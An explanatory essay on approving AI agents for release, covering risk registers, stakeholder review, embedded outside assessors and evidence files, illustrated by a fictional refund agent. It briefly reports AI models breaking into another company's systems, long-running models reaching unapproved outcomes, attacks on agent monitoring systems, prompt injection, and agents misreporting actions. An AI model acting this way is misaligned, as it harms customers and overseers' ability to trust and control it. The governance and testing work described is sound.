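# Approving an AI agent for release: stakeholder review, reassessing risk after testing, and who answers for the decision

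## What is decided when an AI agent is released

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending messages, changing records or spending money, with limited human direction. Before giving people access to an agent, an organisation tests it and fixes the faults found. Some risk remains, so someone has to decide whether that risk is acceptable and answer for the decision if the agent does harm.

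Many agents now entering service run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, describes a loop in which the model plans a step towards the goal, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, returns the results, and can hold an action until a person approves it. A chatbot without this loop can give a wrong answer. Bousetouane points out in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) that an agent can also use the wrong tool, follow a malicious instruction or act outside its approved scope.

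Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to handle 10,000 customer conversations a day. The agent will read order records, write to customers and issue refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone. The retailer and its figures are fictional, but Reid and colleagues mention a real customer-service agent with refund authority, Harmony, at the broadcaster SiriusXM.

A developer is an organisation that builds a model or an agent, and a deployer is one that uses an agent in its own setting. The retailer is both, because its own engineers build the refund agent on a language model from an outside company. It could have bought a finished agent instead, since most of the agent start-ups that Reid and colleagues know of sell narrow, ready-made ones.

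The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI risk framework, that developers and deployers see different risks. Developers often do not know how customers will use a system. Deployers may not notice that their use creates risks the developer did not anticipate, and the developer may not disclose how it measured risk. A good safety report from the model's developer therefore does not answer the retailer's question, because nobody outside the retailer has tried the model with the retailer's refund tool and order records.

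### Staff, selected customers, the public

Release means giving a new group access to an agent. Often the organisation's own staff come first, then selected customers in a limited preview, then everyone (general availability). Each step needs its own decision, because each exposes different people and makes a mistake harder to undo. For example, an employee can catch a bad reply while the refund agent only drafts for service staff, but once the agent writes directly to customers, they see the reply before any employee does.

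Giving staff access to an agent is a release, but it is easy to overlook because no product has launched. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that it gave some staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work unattended for very long periods. Their use revealed unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, strengthened the model and the monitoring, and restored limited access. OpenAI had little reason to invent the failure, but it is the only source for how well the repairs worked. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

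Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, gives model developers similar advice in *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Developers should return to the guidance at each phase of a phased rollout and renew their governance work after a major update, such as connecting a model to live databases. An agent's powers can also grow without any change to the model. If the retailer raised the refund ceiling from $200 to $500, it would need a fresh assessment under the template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies before deployment and again "on every change of authority".

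### The risk register and what it leaves over

NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. *Govern*, part of a companion NIST playbook, gives the usual rule of thumb, risk ≈ impact × likelihood, and describes how organisations place the resulting score on a scale such as red, amber and green. Developers of the most advanced models use the same two quantities. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from risks such as cyber attacks and loss of control over a model.

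A risk register lists these estimates. Each line names a harm, its likelihood and severity, an owner, and the safeguards, which are measures that make the harm less likely or less severe. The refund agent's register starts with three lines, and their likelihoods are guesses until testing begins.

| Harm | How it would happen | Who bears it | First safeguard | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | The agent misreads an order record or accepts a false claim | The retailer, up to $200 each time | A refund ceiling in the payment software | Head of payments |
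| Disclosure of customer data | Prompt injection: someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, to turn it against the retailer | The customers whose details leak | Access to one customer's orders at a time | Head of security |
| Wrongly refused refunds | The agent misunderstands customers with limited English | Those customers | Transfer to a member of staff on request | Head of customer service |

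At 10,000 conversations a day, even a low failure rate causes steady harm, since a fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand will appear about ten times a day. The multiplication rule also has a weakness that should be stated in the register. It gives the same score to a hundred wrong refunds of $20 and a single leak that costs $2,000, although few managers would treat them alike. Only the first line is a loss of the retailer's own money. The other two harms fall on customers, who have no part in the decision unless someone asks them.

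Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. NIST defines it in two ways. Its chapter on framing risk uses an international standard's wording, "risk remaining after risk treatment". *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists what organisations should do, defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The first definition is safer, because the second could lead a careless reader to remove a risk from the register as soon as it had a safeguard. The $200 ceiling, for example, is a safeguard, but it does not prevent wrong refunds below $200.

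### From a list of risks to a recorded decision

The practice of halting work until someone approves the next stage comes from safety engineering. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI companies have begun to adopt the method. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

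NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) includes two decisions on whether to proceed with an AI system. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. After mapping, and before any measurement, NIST expects an organisation to know enough for "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The second decision comes under "manage", where the organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed. Between the two, it has to demonstrate that the residual risk stays within its risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its aims. NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerance.

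NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but this does not affect the go/no-go decision. Organisations usually do not need a regulator's approval to release an agent. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), even the European Union's AI Act does not require official approval before a system goes on the market and relies mainly on providers to assess themselves.

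For an agent, the work between the first gate and the release runs in this order:

1. List the risks, with help from people outside the team, who notice harms that the team does not.
2. Build the safeguards.
3. Test the agent with the safeguards switched on.
4. Reassess: revise each line of the register in the light of the results.
5. Put the agent and the revised register before the reviewers.
6. Decide whether to release, to whom and within what limits.
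7. Record the decision, the reasons and the name of the person who made it.

NIST allows organisations to perform its functions in any order and expects them to repeat the work, so this sequence is a convention, but there are reasons for it. Testing the agent without its safeguards measures a different risk from the one customers will face. Reviewers who meet before the reassessment end up debating the team's first guesses. A bad result at the third step sends the work back to the second, or to the first if the testers have found a harm that nobody listed.

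### Passing tests, ethical review and accepting risk

Three of these steps look alike from outside, because each can end with somebody saying yes.

El Filali and Bedar, in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), distinguish risk assessment from testing. Risk assessment identifies possible harms in advance and settles which of them the organisation will not tolerate. Testing then finds out whether the failures occur, how often and under what conditions. They want test results tied directly to decisions such as approval or rollback, since otherwise the risk assessment is only a declaration. Red-teaming, in which people or AI systems deliberately try to make the agent fail or do harm, can expose unsafe behaviour, but Bousetouane cautions that someone must still decide whether the risk is acceptable.

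Bousetouane, who works for the agent-testing company ProofAgent.ai, proposes a score to support the release decision. It combines four marks out of 100, for behaviour under test, the quality of the instructions and information the agent works from, evidence of compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over the agent. The score is the geometric mean, the fourth root of the four marks multiplied together, which a single bad mark lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Marks of 95, 90, 90 and 10 average 71, but their geometric mean is about 53. A critical safety failure or a prohibited use also caps the score below the level needed for release, whatever the other marks. This is a sound precaution, but whoever chooses the pass mark and the list of forbidden defects is still deciding in advance how much risk to take.

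An ethical review covers whether the organisation should use the agent in this way at all, and whether its harms are distributed fairly. Partnership on AI wants model developers to have a review process that can define when a model should not be released. The refund agent could meet its overall target for correct decisions and still fail this review if most of its wrong refusals went to customers with limited English, which an average over all customers would not show.

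Risk acceptance is the decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to proceed with a stated residual risk. NIST lists it as one of four responses to a risk, along with mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. The retailer could mitigate the risk of wrong refunds by lowering the refund ceiling, transfer part of the loss to an insurer, or avoid the risk by taking the refund tool away. The retailer accepts whatever risk it does not remove or transfer, whether it realizes this or not. A sign-off, which is a named person's recorded statement, should therefore make clear which act it covers. When the test lead signs that the tests are complete, nobody has yet accepted the residual risk. The larger that risk is, the more senior the person who accepts it must be.

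### Approving activities that nobody can list

The first step of this procedure is hard to apply to agents. Conventional risk management, as Reid and colleagues describe it, assesses each new activity before it starts and requires a complete account of what the activity includes. Nobody can list everything a broad agent might do, and its behaviour varies from one run to the next. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the experimental phase because assessors will not authorise systems they cannot characterise, but they don't give a figure.

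Even the narrow refund agent shows the difficulty. A conversation in which it uses its three tools ten times can follow any of 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, sequences, even before counting differences in the messages. Checking each step separately is not enough either, because OpenAI found with its long-running model that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists further obstacles, including the new openings for attack that tools create, and calls for release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its setting.

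The usual answer, according to Reid and colleagues, is to restrict the agent's possible actions until they fit a traditional assessment. The assessor then approves the limits without needing a full list of what the agent might do within them. This works well for money, because if the payment software enforces the ceiling, no sequence of steps can produce a refund of $201. It works less well for disclosure, because limits on access reduce the number of records at risk but don't control what the agent writes about the records it does see. It hardly works at all for wrong refusals, because a refusal doesn't break any limit. Restriction also confines agents to narrow, procedural work.

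Reid and colleagues raise two other possibilities as open questions. An agent could submit its plans for approval case by case. At 10,000 conversations a day and thirty seconds a plan, the retailer would need more than ten people reading plans for full eight-hour shifts, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. Or the organisation could treat the agent like an apprentice and widen its duties as evidence of good work builds up. But while an employer can ask an apprentice to explain what happened and discipline them, no sanction means anything to the refund agent, so a person at the retailer has to answer for it from the first conversation.

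## Who takes part in the review

The person who answers for the refund agent cannot foresee every way it might hurt someone, so the retailer needs other people both when the team first lists the risks and when reviewers examine the revised register. These include people who work for the retailer and people who have never heard of the agent.

A stakeholder is anyone who can affect the agent or be affected by it, including people who never use it. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, recommend mapping the process in which people will use a system. One example is an AI system that designs surgical robot attachments tailored to individual patients. The map for that system shows eight groups, including the radiologists who supply the scans and the fabricators who 3D-print the tool. It also includes the patient, who never uses the software.

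The agent's list of permissions is a good place to start, because an agent affects people almost entirely through its tools. For each permission, the team asks whom a wrong use would harm.

| Permission | People its use could harm | Who at the retailer would know |
|---|---|---|
| Read order records | The customer, and anyone else named in an order, such as the recipient of a gift | Security and data protection staff |
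| Write to customers | Customers who act on a wrong reply, and the service staff who take the angry call afterwards | Service staff |
| Issue refunds of up to $200 | The retailer, and a customer whose account a thief has taken over | The payments and fraud teams |
| Refuse a refund | Customers with valid claims, especially those with limited English | Service staff |

The last row is easy to miss because nobody has to grant an agent permission to refuse. The gift recipient is also easy to miss. The agent could give her address to a stranger, but she may never have dealt with the retailer, so a survey of customers would not reach her.

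The team then adds the people who build, run, secure and supervise the agent, and those who work beside it. For the retailer, these are its engineers, the company that supplies the language model, the staff who can switch the agent off, the security team, and the service staff who take over difficult conversations and whose jobs may change. Douglas and colleagues also include insurers, regulators and accident investigators. Because the list could grow indefinitely, the team can reasonably stop when another name adds no new harm or safeguard to the register. Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard on AI impact assessment, likewise document the people a system directly affects and then other interested parties.

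Identifying these people also changes how to read the register. Douglas and colleagues define ethical risk as any risk associated with an AI system that may cause stakeholders to fail in their ethical responsibilities towards other stakeholders. They assume that only people have such responsibilities, so the retailer, not the agent, can wrong a customer. For each risk, they ask who decides to take it, who benefits and who is exposed. When the agent refuses a valid claim, for example, the retailer took the risk, but the customer loses money that the retailer keeps, so the error never appears as a loss in the retailer's accounts.

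Their definition also covers wrongs that happen to cause no harm, such as reckless driving that hits nobody. If the retailer knew that its agent often misread messages in broken English and released it anyway, it would wrong those customers even in a week when none of them had a claim. The definition doesn't measure how large a risk is, so the retailer still needs its estimates of likelihood and severity.

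### Informed, consulted, concurring or holding a veto

"Involving stakeholders" can mean anything from emailing them to letting them make the decision. Four roles cover most cases, and the retailer should tell each participant their role before the review begins.

| Role | What the participant can do | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn of the release in time to prepare for it | The company that processes card payments |
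| Consulted | Give a view while the decision can still change, and receive an answer | A panel of customers |
| Must concur | Sign that one stated matter is in order. A refusal goes to a more senior manager, who can override it in writing | The head of customer service, on whether staff can handle the transferred conversations |
| Holds a veto | Stop the release, with no appeal inside the review | The head of security, only on whether the agent can open another customer's orders |

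Concurrence and a veto differ in what happens when a reviewer refuses. If the reviewer's concurrence is required, a senior person must put their name to the disagreement, whereas a veto blocks the release. US military safety practice uses concurrence, requiring representatives of the users to concur formally before anyone accepts the more serious risks. A veto suits matters on which the retailer would not give up safety for any cost saving, and these should be few. If reviewers are asked only to "sign off", their role is unclear, and a manager who thought she had a veto may discover after the release that her colleagues were only asking for her opinion.

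### Should every stakeholder have to sign?

A stricter rule would require every stakeholder to sign before release. There is a strong argument from legitimacy for this rule, because customers with limited English bear a risk that others chose and profit from. Douglas and colleagues call people in this position dependent on the decision-maker and warn that the decision-maker may come to dominate them. Requiring their signatures would give these customers some power over the decision.

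The builders also lack knowledge that others have. Douglas and colleagues note that different groups perceive different risks, and that engineers tend to rank their own objective measures above the public's view of a danger. The retailer's service staff might know, for example, that customers who struggle to describe a fault in English often send a photograph of it, which engineers would not learn from the order records. If the agent cannot read photographs, it will refuse many of these customers' claims.

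But every added signature is another chance of delay. Suppose twelve people must sign and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 46%. Some refusals would be right, but a person can also withhold a required signature to win something unrelated to the agent. Even reviewers acting in good faith can make conflicting demands. Casey Flores, a security analyst writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a privacy team that wants an AI system's data moved to a separate table, while the security team accepts the original table as long as the transfer is encrypted. The manager sponsoring the system has no way to choose between them. Flores recommends a governance council that sets the order of the reviews, fixes their deadlines and gives the sponsor a single answer.

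Requiring many people to sign off can also weaken responsibility. The head of payments may assume that the security team read the test conversations, while the security team assumes that customer service did. If nobody read them and the agent later causes harm, the people who approved it may be unable to explain why they did.

The customers have elected nobody to sign for them. A consumer charity could speak knowledgeably about refund disputes, but it could not bind customers to a decision, and the retailer would be tempted to pick a charity likely to agree.

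On balance, the retailer should require signatures only from people who own a line of the register or control a safeguard, and should answer in writing each objection from anyone else it consults. This keeps responsibility traceable, but the drawback is that customers are consulted without having a vote.

### Consultation that changes nothing

Critics have distrusted this arrangement for decades. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation in US public planning on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Informing and consulting people sit on the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism because participants cannot make anyone act on their views. The retailer's customer panel is token participation on this scale. A power to concur would come closer to what Arnstein called partnership, two rungs above consultation.

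Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, apply a similar critique to AI under the name "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labelling images or correcting a system's errors, often without pay and without knowing it. Consultation means short projects in which designers ask for views and then leave. Justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, and they doubt that a company selling machine learning can manage it. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares these three forms to Arnstein's ladder.

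Sloane and colleagues warn that when cities require participation workshops before issuing a permit, experts can hold the workshops for show and ignore what people tell them. They argue from examples and do not measure how often this happens. A rule that every stakeholder must sign before release could likewise become a formality, because the team would have a clear incentive to focus on getting the signatures. Sloane and colleagues also point out that companies pay for consultation early in a product's life and then expect it to cover new settings at no extra cost. If the retailer consults customers in one country and later releases the agent in five, the original panel tells it little about the other four.

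*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) says organisations should consider who mainly benefits from a participatory exercise. If customers in a limited preview spend their evenings correcting the refund agent, the retailer gets free testing, and it should at least tell them so and pay them.

For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts for an hour each between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees approved of public participation but could describe few projects of their own. The method they mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, usually specialists rather than members of the public. Where participation happened, it was piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. One interviewee remembered being told to "go back and get a different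 answer", and described how a company could reassure itself by saying, "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

Twelve interviews cannot show how common any of this was, and the companies have changed a lot since then. But Groves and colleagues recruited many interviewees who were already interested in the subject, so the sample should have favoured companies that practised participation. Even these people had little to report, which makes the finding more credible. The obstacles they named were mostly mundane. Participation costs money, no team clearly owns it, staff lack the skills, and companies see a commercial risk in publishing what they learned.

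The interviewees also found it harder to consult people about general-purpose systems than about a product with a specific use. The retailer has an advantage over the company that trained its model, because the retailer can show a customer an actual refused claim and ask what went wrong.

### When the people affected cannot be gathered

Most of the people the refund agent affects won't attend a review meeting, but the retailer can still hear from some of them and from people who know their situation.

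Service staff are the cheapest source of information about customers' problems, and often the best, because they already hear the complaints. But an employee who expects the agent to replace her may exaggerate its faults, and one who hopes to run it may play them down. The retailer should ask staff what they have seen customers struggle with, and separately how the agent will affect their own work, so that one answer does not influence the other.

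A paid panel gives more direct evidence. The retailer could recruit twelve customers with limited English, hire interpreters, and have each person try to claim a refund from a test version of the agent. If a problem affects one in ten such customers and the panel is a random sample of them, the chance that at least one member runs into it is 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 72%. For a problem that affects one in a hundred, the chance is 11%. A panel will therefore find common problems and miss most of the rare ones, which the retailer has to look for in testing and old complaint records.

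Someone has to act as a proxy for people who cannot take part, such as the gift recipient. A privacy adviser can do this if the retailer pays a fee fixed in advance and records whom the adviser was asked to consider. Large developers rely heavily on expert advisers. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) lists a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Doctors know a lot about distressed patients, but consulting them is not the same as consulting patients, so the register should show which group the organisation heard from.

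### Outside assessors and their terms

Customers can describe how an error harms them, but they cannot inspect the system that made it. Outside assessors can inspect the system if the company gives them access. Until 2026, they mostly tested models with limited access. Under the terms OpenAI described in 2025, assessors signed confidentiality agreements, and the company had to approve their publications. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, accepted such conditions when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and disclosed that the company's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

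Embedded assessors work inside the company, usually on its premises, with access to its staff, systems and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The assessors could not query the model involved.

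In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than he promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI staff use, and says this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.

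Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected most to the limits on talking to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The criticism seems fair to me as a matter of method, because assessors can only request documents they know exist, and outsiders find out about the rest through casual conversation.

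Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026, in Ukrainian). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as embedded evaluators.

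Evaluators need enough time as well as access to the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, cites a European code of practice under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

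Payment is harder to settle than access. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors regardless of their findings, and some declined. Transluce takes no money for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which also acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. An assessor that turns down a fee can still have a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back. Transluce, for example, hopes to return to OpenAI for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

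The right to publish determines how much anyone outside the company can learn. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only staff use. For those models, the only release decision is whether to give them to staff. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the full report. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's terms, which rule out redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

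According to Sizov, Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. Its redaction right was broader for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covering any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement.

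Charnock and colleagues propose a narrow right of redaction, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a senior employee who must answer for the company's response. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole if it has an end date.

Assessors' conflicts of interest matter a great deal because outsiders must take so much on trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises that standard for covering evaluators' current work for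 the company or a direct competitor but not their recent jobs or pending offers. He cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Goodfire shows how complicated these ties can become. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which turned the idea down. None of this proves bias, and banning every such tie might leave few qualified assessors. Bak-Coleman describes a milder rule used by two American heart associations, which let an expert with a tie to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.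 Under a similar rule, a release review could consult that expert, but the expert could not concur in the decision.

The retailer can borrow most of this on a smaller scale. It could hire a tester for two weeks, provide a copy of the agent with its real tools and invented order records, and let the tester question any engineer or member of the service staff. It would fix the fee before the work starts and pay it regardless of the result. The tester would declare any work for the retailer or the model's supplier in the past four years, and any job or contract under discussion. The report would go to the engineers and the person who decides on the release at the same time, so that nobody can soften it on the way.

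## What the ethical review asks and the evidence it needs

Besides the outside tester's report, the reviewers need the team's answers to a fixed set of questions and a file of evidence to check those answers against. They should ask the questions before anyone builds the agent, when the idea is still easy to drop, and again once the test results are in.

### Eight questions

The list starts with whether the organisation needs an agent, because a "no" there makes the other questions unnecessary.

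1. Is an agent the right solution at all? The team has to compare it with a credible alternative. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, a method for planning an agent's deployment, suggest conventional automation or a service that people deliver. Comparing the agent with doing nothing makes almost any agent look good.
2. Which powers does the agent need? The team gives a reason for each permission and describes what would stop working without it. A permission that might be useful later can wait until then.
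3. Who gains, and who bears the harm? A good answer names particular groups, and states what the organisation will do for anyone who bears a risk without sharing the benefit.
4. Do people know that they are dealing with an agent? Reviewers should see the exact notice and where it appears. A company that buys an agent cannot assume it comes with one. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of public information about 30 widely used agents, found no documented practice of disclosure by default for 21 of them.
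5. Can people contest or reverse what the agent does? The team names who can overturn a decision and how quickly, and lists the actions that nobody can undo.
6. How does each group fare separately? The team reports error rates for every group that the risk register mentions, with the number of test cases in each.
7. What will happen to the workers? Reviewers should look for a commitment they can hold the team to. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a Stanford University panel that reviewed a proposal for AI tutors and asked what would make them help teachers rather than replace them. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for a room with a teacher present.
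8. How could someone misuse the agent? Each foreseeable misuse needs a safeguard. Applicants to the Stanford panel at first tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely, so the panel began to require a plan for dealing with it.

An answer is adequate if the reviewers can check it, even if it is bad news for the team. For example, if the team admits that nobody can undo a leak of customer data, it has properly answered the question about whether harm can be reversed, and the reviewers can ask for tighter limits on access.

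### Alternatives, powers and appeals for the refund agent

Suppose that 2,000 of the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations include a refund claim, and that in 1,200 of these the warehouse has already scanned the returned item. Ordinary software can pay those 1,200 claims by a fixed rule, which prompt injection can't affect. The other 800 need judgement. At five minutes each, they would take staff about 67 hours a day, or just over eight full shifts. If the agent drafts each decision and an employee checks the draft in one minute, the work falls to less than two shifts.

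Letting the agent decide alone therefore saves less than two shifts a day compared with having it draft decisions for employees to check. A team that compared it with deciding all 2,000 claims by hand would report a saving of about 21 shifts. Letting the agent decide alone may have other benefits. Customers would get decisions at night, and it would avoid the risk that an employee who checks 480 drafts in a shift may soon approve them without reading. But the team has to argue for these benefits explicitly, because they are what the retailer gets in return for the extra risk.

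By asking which powers the agent needs, reviewers can remove a harm before anyone has to test for it. To settle a claim, the agent needs to know what the customer bought, what they paid and when it arrived. It doesn't need a gift recipient's address, and if the retailer hides that field, an attacker cannot extract the address through the agent. The power to refuse is harder to take away. The retailer could allow the agent only to pay a claim or pass it to staff, but the agent might still tell a customer that the claim looks hopeless, and the customer might give up. Testers would therefore also have to check whether the agent discourages customers from pursuing claims.

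If the agent wrongly refuses a customer's claim, the customer can recover the money only by appealing. The retailer could put a link to a member of staff under every refusal, in several languages, and promise a decision within two working days. The employee should look at the claim before reading the agent's reasons, so that those reasons do not influence the second decision. A low number of appeals would not show that the refusals are correct, because customers with limited English may find it hardest to appeal. To check the refusals, staff could review fifty at random each day and decide them again, which would take about four hours at five minutes each.

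### The evidence file

The file should let a reviewer who has never met the team reconstruct what the testers did. Eight documents cover most of it.

| Document | What it has to contain | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | The exact model, instructions, tools, settings and safeguards in the tests | The last change came after the tests |
| Permission list | Everything the agent can read, change or spend, exported from the system itself | Someone typed the list from a design document |
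| Test coverage | The number of tests for each line of the risk register, and the kinds of customer they represent | One total for all tests |
| Failures | Every failure, with its cause, repair and retest | "Fixed", with no retest |
| Untested matters | Each known gap and the reason for it | An empty page |
| Red-team findings | What the attackers tried, how long they had and what worked | No record of time or methods |
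| Stakeholder objections | Each objection in the person's own words, with a written response | A statement that the team consulted everyone |
| Shutdown rehearsal | Who switched the agent off, how long it took and what happened to unfinished refunds | A plan that nobody has tried |

The version matters more than it does for most software, because changing one sentence in an agent's instructions can change its behaviour. The retailer's supplier may also replace the underlying model. A 2025 US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo on federal use of AI gives a useful rule for when old tests no longer count. The memo treats a modification as significant if it alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading.

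Cuneo and colleagues want each test requirement to state the claim, the method, the pass criterion, the population, the workload, the version and how the team handles uncertainty. For example, a team could replace "the agent handles refunds well" with the testable claim that version 4.2 wrongly refuses no more than 2% of 1,000 valid refund requests written in limited English. If a safeguard exists but nobody has evaluated it, Cuneo and colleagues record it as "not yet demonstrated" so that readers don't assume it passed. Their own method is also undemonstrated, since their only worked example is a fictional bank, but these precautions take little effort.

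According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), no accepted standard defines how much testing an agent needs. The paper cites evidence that only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover matters such as security, privacy, performance and resilience. At that rate, a file with 1,000 passing tests would include about 75 that cover any of these matters. A reviewer should therefore not be reassured by a large total until the team has broken it down by harm.

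Huo and colleagues also want organisations to record each step of a run, including every use of a tool, because many failures don't show in the final answer. The refund agent could pay the right amount without checking that the item came back, or report that it had paid a refund when the payment had failed. For this reason, Cuneo and colleagues distinguish an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of what happened, which for the retailer is the payment system's log.

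Averages can hide a problem, often without anyone intending it. Imagine 1,000 test claims, 100 of them written by customers with limited English. If the agent decides 950 correctly, the team can report 95% accuracy. But if 30 of the 50 errors fall on those 100 claims, the agent gets 30% of them wrong and only about 2% of the rest. The team has to choose the groups before testing, because it cannot break results down by group if it never labelled them. The risk reassessment covers whether a smaller difference could be due to chance.

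Another common weakness is a repair that was not properly retested. The agent's behaviour varies between runs, so a fault may appear in only one run out of twenty. A single rerun would then show no fault 95% of the time, even if the repair did nothing. The file should give the number of reruns. It should also confirm that the testers repeated the tests the agent had passed before the repair, because a change that stops wrong refunds may cause more wrong refusals.

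The shutdown rehearsal shows whether the retailer can limit a failure that the tests missed. If conversations are spread evenly over the day, about seven start every minute, so a shutdown that takes half an hour exposes about 200 more customers to the failure. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. Some business platforms only let a company stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. A retailer with several agents on such a platform might hesitate to stop a faulty one, so it should learn about this limit before an emergency.

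A reviewer with only an hour can still pick three failures at random, follow each from the raw log to the repair and the retest, and check that the version number on the tests matches the version the team wants to release. If the team cannot produce the log within the hour, the file is probably based on somebody's summary.

### What existing instruments demand

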